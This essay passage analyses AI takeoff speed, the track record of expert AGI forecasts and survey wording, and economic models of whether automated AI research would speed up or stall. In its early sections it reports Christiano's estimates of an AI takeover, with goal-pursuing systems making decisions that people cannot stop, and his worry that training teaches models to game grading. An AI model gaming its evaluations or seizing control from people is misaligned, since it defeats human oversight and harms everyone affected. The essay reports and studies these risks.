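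Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one, would still be astonishing to live through. In its fastest decades, China's economy grew by about 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. In Christiano's scenario, the whole world would grow nearly twice as fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes a similar point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but terrible to ski down. In the forecast it discusses, Davidson expected AI to go from his 20% starting point to 100% in about three years, and to be significantly superhuman within another year.

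Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over the essay in 2021. Christiano had already said that the disagreement was mainly about the years *before* superintelligence. So far, those years look economically ordinary, with economic growth nowhere near 19% a year. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be less than a tenth of one percent of world output.

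This makes it hard to hold both gradualist views. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, weaker systems may have little time to transform the economy before much stronger ones arrive. Output could then grow at an ordinary pace until superintelligence exists, and the eventual change would be more abrupt, at least by Christiano's measure.

In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, quoted in Wells (2026), *Driverless*, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions on Earth, and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would slow it down. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he worries about rewarding models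 for high scores in training, which can teach them to game the grading instead of helping people.

Christiano gave shorter-range estimates a few days later in an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown, at perhaps one in three. He also thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%. These are one expert's judgments, but they are striking because he was for years the best-known critic of the sudden-jump view. He has joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he was speaking for himself in the interview.

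His new forecast doesn't necessarily contradict his old argument, because AI can improve smoothly and still get out of control, particularly if it improves faster than anyone can check it. But a superintelligence in late 2027 would follow years of growth at around 3%. This scenario would count as a fast takeoff by his definition, unless superintelligence needed several years to double the world's output.

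### Research that doesn't wait for customers

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is that AI development "itself is increasingly automated". This is also the usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. An AI company doesn't have to convince hospitals or factories before it uses a new model in its own research. It already has the computers and the staff, and it can change its working methods without asking a regulator, so the last two stages of the table can be very short. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees went from getting short snippets of code from chatbots to having agents write and edit entire files.

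The reply is sound for research, though limited computing power and long training times may still slow the work. It doesn't show that the rest of the economy would speed up too. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people who predict society will rapidly become unrecognisable are really imagining the whole economy improving itself, with every physical and human constraint gone. Narayanan agrees that companies might achieve some form of recursive self-improvement soon, but he doesn't think it would put everyone out of work, since the new system would still face clinical trials, cautious employers and the law.

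Critics find this too reassuring. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that a gradual start doesn't show AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement succeeds.

The outside limits also hold back benefits more than some kinds of harm. A company needs trials and approval to sell a cancer drug, but someone using AI to break into a power company's computers needs neither, and an AI system doing it for reasons of its own wouldn't either. Armies that fear a rival will adopt AI first may adopt it sooner than hospitals do. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect cheap houses and new medicines to take a long time, but a much weaker reason to think the dangers will.

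Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people can keep AI systems from gaining such power by limiting what the systems are allowed to do and making society more resilient. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI were well behaved, and that preventing it will take hard political work. An employer who sees a competitor save money by handing decisions to AI may be tempted to do the same.

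## How far forecasts of the date can be trusted

Institutions that need decades to adapt will have that long only if human-level machines arrive or spread slowly. Since at least 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, questioned 67 computer scientists, researchers have polled one another about when such machines will arrive. Later surveys have reached thousands of people, but the forecast dates still depend heavily on how the question is worded and who answers it.

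### What researchers have answered since 2012

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) invited about 550 people to take a survey in 2012 and 2013, and 170 responded. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that a machine could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming no major disruption to science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

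The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on one group, people who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence. They supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their own median was also 2040. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. One of them was the hundred most-cited authors in AI, of whom only 29 replied. The overall mean was much later, at 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull an average up. The mean also leaves out seven people who ticked "never".

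Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences a harder question: when will unaided machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is based on the first round, which 352 researchers answered. The Forecasting Research Institute instead runs a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which had more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters when it began in 2025. The panel answered its question about AGI in April and May 2026.

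| Survey | Who answered | What machines must do | Even odds by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | About 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | About 2060 | 38 |
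| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | A standing panel | Outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens this century | 24 |

The forecast date in AI Impacts' surveys hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The forecast date for automating every *occupation* moved even more, from 2164 to 2116. If little more than a year of news can shift a forecast by 48 years, that forecast is too unstable to plan around.

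*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether forecasts of a shorter wait for human-level AI reflect real progress or the old habit of predicting it in 15 to 25 years. The habit can't explain everything, since researchers predicted a wait of 45 years in 2016 and 38 in 2022. But the panel in 2026 predicted as long a wait as AI Impacts did in 2023, after three years of rapid progress. The two groups answered different questions, so the matching forecasts may not mean that anyone postponed a date.

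Asking the same people twice shows whether their forecasts change. *Forecasting AI Progress* found that researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 gave stable dates for human-level AI. The expert panel repeated a question about AI's importance in 2040 after nine months, using a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups did change their minds, but only modestly given how quickly AI improved in those nine months.

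### What lies behind the panel's 2050

Headlines tend to omit that the panel's date assumes more than half of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the probability of that at 80%. Assuming it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Multiplying each of these chances by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. The calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but it shows that "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the experts said. It also gives a one-in-five chance of AGI within thirteen years, well before the median date, which is far larger than the chance of most disasters that governments prepare for.

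In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts. The other half came from the uncertainty each expert expressed. Even if the experts came to agree, their shared forecast would probably still cover a wide range of outcomes.

### How recent forecasts turned out

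Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2050, but forecasters have made many short-range predictions about AI that can be checked. In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate technology, weapons and other subjects. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to four AI results that later happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

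| Result | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

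Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four results, but this assumes the results were independent. The same general improvement in language models led to all four, so it is fairer to count one large mistake about how fast the models would improve than four separate ones.

The forecasters underestimated some technologies but greatly overestimated others, such as removing carbon dioxide directly from the air. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the real amount was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

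METR's time horizon provides a more recent test. The panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

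The experts' longer-range forecast looks weaker still. They gave even odds that a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate by 2030, while the superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The experts' answers imply that task length would grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030, doubling every two and a half to three years. If it instead doubled every six months, which is slower than some recent estimates, it would grow from 3.1 hours in May 2026 to eight hours around January 2027. Perhaps the experts expected an abrupt slowdown, but I suspect many of them didn't work out what growth rate their two answers implied.

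Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". The expert panel did better than the 2024 survey, with its median member giving a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help substantially, by 2040.

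Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. His forecasts were higher than most, but AI had already reached 94% by September. The heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Anyone who had assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to eighteen months to come true would have forecast well.

Most of these errors concern test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected little visible effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. The record is good evidence that experts have underestimated how fast AI improves at tasks that are easy to mark. It is weaker evidence that 2050 is too late for machines that beat top professionals in every desk job, because that also depends on work that is hard to mark and on skills people learn over years. The institute found almost no link between short-range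 accuracy in the tournament and beliefs about long-run catastrophic risk, so forecasters who did well on benchmarks may not be more reliable about the distant future.

### How the dates in *AI 2027* moved

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. Its authors, who include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, belong to a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In their scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was roughly the single year they thought most likely, though many readers took it to be their median, the date by which they thought this more likely than not. A long tail of late possibilities makes a forecast's median later than its most likely year, and Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030.

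Their dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The group now defines its milestones by what a company would be willing to give up. A company has an *automated coder* when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a *superhuman AI researcher* when it would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.

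| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The spring revision shows how sensitive such dates are. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had revised its measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

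In a simple calculation, going from one hour to a working year of about 2,000 hours takes 11 doublings, which last five years at 5.5 months each but three years and eight months at 4 months each. The higher requirement of three years' work would add another six months. The group's model is more complicated, but a modest change in one rate and one person's impression of a new model can move the date by a year or two.

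By August the group was dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo guessed that AI already made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder in spring 2028. He was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date. The group admits that its members may have been partly thinking of the answers when they chose their inputs, although they tried not to.

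In August they also noticed that some of them had been allowing for government intervention while others had not. They settled on forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible. This affects any comparison with the expert panel's dates, because a panel member who expects regulation or a war might give a later date while agreeing entirely about the technology.

Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows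 development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's estimate concerns the automation of AI research, but he points out that people who forecast late dates usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is excellent at everything. They think AI would still need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's findings are not evidence either way on that. He is right about this, so the findings should change forecasts for automated AI research much more than forecasts for automated law or medicine.

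Revising a date when new evidence arrives is good practice, and forecasters who never do so deserve more suspicion. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion. But it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group acknowledges doesn't appear to have happened. The median date has moved by two years or more in both directions within twenty months, so it should come with a wide margin of error.

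### Why informed people differ by decades

Forecasters disagree less when they specify the machine they mean. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey about five scenarios, from fairly narrow systems that would transform society to something close to human-level AI. The forecasts for the narrow scenarios had the earliest dates and the least uncertainty. Building a machine only a little beyond today's takes fewer steps, and those steps are easier to imagine, so forecasters have less to get wrong.

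Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded, even when it describes the same machine. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the probability will reach 50%, and others for the probability by a given year. Answers given as probabilities tend to imply later dates, although both questions should produce the same forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in 2023, when it asked about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they filled in a "1 in X" chance after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. Very small probabilities are unusually hard to estimate, so wording probably affects dates much less.

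One of the expert panel's questions had a serious problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description when the time came. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that the two are different. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best prediction is that 34% of the panel will choose "rapid", well above the 20% chance she gives it of happening.

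Some respondents had probably answered the wrong question, and one superforecaster admitted that he had. The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended asking about the panel's vote by arguing that people in 2030 may still disagree about which description came true, whereas anyone can count votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger of the institute added that each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. The argument for asking about the vote is reasonable, but an expert's forecast of the vote doesn't show how likely that expert thinks each outcome is. Asking for the probability directly and then asking a question that can be scored, as titotal suggested, would provide both.

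The panel's AGI question also depends on a future vote, but experts answer it with the probability that a majority will agree, which is much closer to what they believe. An expert who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived would still give a later date than she would for AGI itself.

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the wording. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 123 people voted on when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% said more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds of AI doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. People who think a goal is achievable are more likely to attend a conference about it. But even the 2009 group was too cautious about a simpler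 task, expecting a machine to pass a nine-year-old's school exams around 2030. In AI Impacts' first survey, researchers from Asia also gave very different dates from those in North America, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

Forecasters also have to choose between following a recent trend and expecting a return to normal. In early 2025, AI had been improving unusually fast for about a year. Todd didn't know whether this would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued. He also misread how test scores rise. If the odds of success grow steadily, a model that goes from 2% to 4% has made about as much progress as one that goes from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects two more percentage points each year will therefore expect far too little progress in the middle of the curve and too much near the top, where few problems remain.

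Forecasters may have financial or other reasons to favour an early or late date, but the effect on their forecasts is hard to measure. The head of an AI company can raise money more easily if human-level AI seems close. The AI Futures Project wants frontier development to pause, and an early date makes a pause more urgent. An academic who has spent years dismissing the subject may find it embarrassing to change their mind. But in the panel's first three surveys, economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, slightly more than chance would produce. This is evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry exaggerates, though only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for one of five leading AI companies.

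### What a median date can support

A median of 2050 is good evidence that human-level AI within a few decades is a mainstream expert view, but it can't serve as a deadline. A panel whose members all say 2050 has the same median as one in which equal numbers say 2030 and 2080 and one member says 2050, but a government would need very different plans for the two.

Surveys also go out of date quickly. The panel last answered questions on AGI before OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution and METR released its report on Anthropic. Its members would probably give an earlier date now, but perhaps not much earlier, because most of them had changed their views on AI's importance only a little over the previous nine months.

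Agreement between forecasters is weaker evidence when they are all reacting to the same news. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people besides the AI Futures Project who reconsidered their dates after METR's report. One of them, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR has overestimated the effect of AI, those revisions will share the error.

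A forecast of when AI will reach human level also does not show how fast it will improve afterwards. Müller and Bostrom asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after reaching human level. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty years, although the most-cited researchers put the thirty-year figure at 50%.

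## Whether self-improvement would speed up or fade

Whether superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years or thirty depends largely on two opposing effects. Better AI systems do better research, as Good pointed out, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Economists model both effects with an equation that requires only school algebra. Since 2025, several researchers have applied it to a software-driven explosion, in which algorithms, code and data improve while the stock of chips stays the same.

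### One equation with two outcomes

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. For AI, it becomes:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good model. L is research labour, and k is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the rate of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast (2^0.6), because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, then after each doubling of A the same researchers make progress at 76% of their previous rate.

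While people do the research, a company that wants more researchers has to hire them. Once AI does all of it, better software supplies them. Chips that ran 100,000 artificial researchers can run 200,000 after A doubles, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and progress speeds up as the software improves, while a smaller λ means progress slows down. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the artificial workforce, so when r is above 1, doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the workforce, and the next doubling of effort takes less time.

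Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which appears when the equation gives the yearly gain in A instead of its percentage growth. Everywhere else in this section, r means the ratio. The threshold is 1 for both, but with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.

The table compares two invented cases. In both, λ is 0.6, A starts at 1, and efficiency is growing sixfold a year when AI takes over the research.

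| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **r** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **First doubling of efficiency** | 4.3 months | 5.0 months |
| **Fifth doubling** | 2.5 months | 8.7 months |
| **Time to reach 32 times the starting efficiency** | 17 months | 33 months |
| **Pace of progress by then** | Twice the starting pace | Half the starting pace |

When β is 0.4, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 2.5 years, when efficiency has risen 100,000-fold. When β is 0.8, the pace halves after about 2.8 years, but software is still improving quickly by ordinary standards.

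These cases assume that the pace doesn't jump when AI takes over the research, but it might jump a great deal. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that one company could run 20 million artificial researchers. Their co-authors include Hinton, fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and people at OpenAI and Anthropic. They base the figure on OpenAI's chips, which can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and on a model using roughly 500,000 tokens for a task that would take a researcher a working day. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, and assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

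If the effective workforce grows only a hundredfold and λ is 0.6, progress immediately becomes about 16 times as fast. With β at 0.8, the pace falls from then on, but the first year still brings more than five years' worth of progress at the old rate. An r below 1 therefore rules out a lasting acceleration, but a large burst is still possible if the new researchers have enough chips for their experiments.

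### What past research shows about r

Ideas have become harder to find in every field that economists have studied closely. As Chan and colleagues relate, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed much more research to keep progressing at the same rate.

This is good evidence that β is above zero, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. In chips, for example, the eighteenfold rise in research per doubling of transistors, which Thorstad cites, amounts to just over four doublings of effort between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times over the same period, which makes r about 5. Progress in chips still didn't become explosive, because a faster chip doesn't turn into an extra chip engineer. The figure is also too generous for a comparison with AI software, since Bloom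 and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as researchers.

The most quoted estimates for AI itself come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers in three branches of AI as a proxy for research labour, and compared its growth with estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares some of these with his own estimate and an older one from computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

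| Field | Central estimate of r | Likely range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Language models** | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| **Computer vision** | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| **Cost of running and training AI models** | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| **Computer chess** | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate has serious problems. Counting papers on language misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the "residual connections" used in language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. Economists have tested the equation on economies where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply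 the workforce by thousands.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency improved about threefold. Weighting computing and staff by their shares of spending puts r at about 0.96, just below the threshold. But OpenAI also learned from outside researchers, whose numbers and computing power probably grew more slowly than its own. Counting them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise r.

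Turning r into a date is also difficult. Chan and colleagues used the averages of Ho and Whitfill's exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and started with efficiency doubling every four and a half months. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast, so what takes a year at today's pace would take five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if adding researchers made each one more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents like this unrealistic, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β individually. If r stays the same but λ is 0.6, progress takes about three years to reach the tenfold pace instead. The ratio determines whether progress speeds up, but how soon it does depends on the difference λ − β, about which the data provide very little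 information.

### Whether researchers can do without more experiments

Doubling the number of artificial researchers without adding chips means each can run at most half as many experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this limit as one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its research money on computing and one-third on people. If research output depends on the two in those proportions, doubling the researchers alone would raise it by only 26% (2^(1/3)). It would take three such increases to double output, so r would also fall to a third of its previous value. The estimate for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates would also fall below 1.

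Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can replace computing power. They used data on pay, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how strongly companies change their mix of researchers and computing when one gets cheaper relative to the other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, and companies respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2.

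If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, and the outcome depends on r, as before. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, but in that case human researchers could cause one without automation. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Their two versions of the estimate give opposite answers. When they measure research computing in the ordinary way, the elasticity is 2.58. When they count how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, it is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

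The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' pay. Computing became much cheaper, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This suggests that they could use computing in place of researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment at nearly full size rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that they had no good substitute for them.

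Neither answer deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had just 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, so that version of the estimate could be badly wrong. The more optimistic version is also fragile, because when they calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below their threshold.

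In practice, the outcome depends on whether researchers can learn from experiments on small models what will work on large ones. They already predict some properties of large models from much smaller ones, and better methods could extend this. But some improvements hardly show up at small scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which helps large models far more than small ones.

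One study suggests that improvements that depend on scale have dominated. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Tadepalli describes, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers could explain a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. Much of what looks like software progress may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips each year. If so, estimates of r from that period are too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

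A shortage of computing might also limit the speed-up without preventing it. One formula in Forethought's research note (reproduced under the title *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*) implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That would still fit a year's progress into twelve days. But the formula is a poor guide to conditions very different from today's. It implies, absurdly, that if a company had today's staff but its only computer was a man with an abacus, modern chips could speed up its AI research only about fourfold.

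### Data and the tasks AI cannot do

A larger workforce may also run short of training data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet data is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts instead. Much AI research can be checked this way, since an agent that rewrites training code can find out within minutes whether the new version runs faster.

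AI could therefore get rapidly better at AI research without improving as quickly at everything else. For this reason, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of ability separately in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their model, software efficiency can accelerate while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy do not. A company might end up with AI that is excellent at optimising code but still mediocre at running a hospital.

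They also explain how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If AI can improve only one part of the training process, the rest becomes a bottleneck. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

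Tadepalli's model centers on the work that has not yet been automated. He objects to the usual equation because it treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one brilliant one. If that were right, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli doubts that any number of them could.

In his model, an explosion requires two conditions. The cost of running AI has to fall fast enough, because otherwise the number of artificial researchers stays almost fixed and automating more tasks only leaves fewer of them for each task. AI also has to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or a few people will hold up a vast artificial workforce. Each condition has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines what happens in the long run.

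For the running costs, Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff, which gives the 1.07 in the table. For the human tasks, he uses METR's time horizons and estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a value of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He gets this value by treating the 96 METR tasks with measured human times as typical of AI research, but they are probably easier to grade than a decision about what to investigate next year.

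He then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges that published studies allow. Both conditions held in 49% of them, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on how he chose the ranges, and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. If experiments are as important as Ho and Whitfill's calculation suggests, 1.07 is much too high. On the other hand, AI might choose research directions far better than any person could, and the model doesn't distinguish that from working more cheaply.

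### When one loop strengthens another

AI progress could also come from hardware, since better AI could help engineers design chips and earn money to pay for more of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study these connections in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that automating research on both software and hardware could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, as long as automation advanced quickly enough.

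Cunningham and colleagues show how loops add up. A loop's strength is the further percentage improvement that a 1% improvement eventually produces after passing through every step. If software alone returns 0.7%, its progress slows down. But if AI's earnings also pay for more training chips and more research chips, and each of these routes returns another 0.2%, the total is 1.1%. That is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which none of the routes could produce alone.

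The loops through money and chips are much slower than the one through software, because chip factories take years to build. So software progress might begin to fade after automation and pick up again years later, when more chips arrive. Politicians who saw progress slowing could easily conclude too early that the danger had passed.

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the software loop is now, before full automation. They multiply three numbers:

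- **The return to research** is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- **The effect of software on ability** is about 6.5, measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
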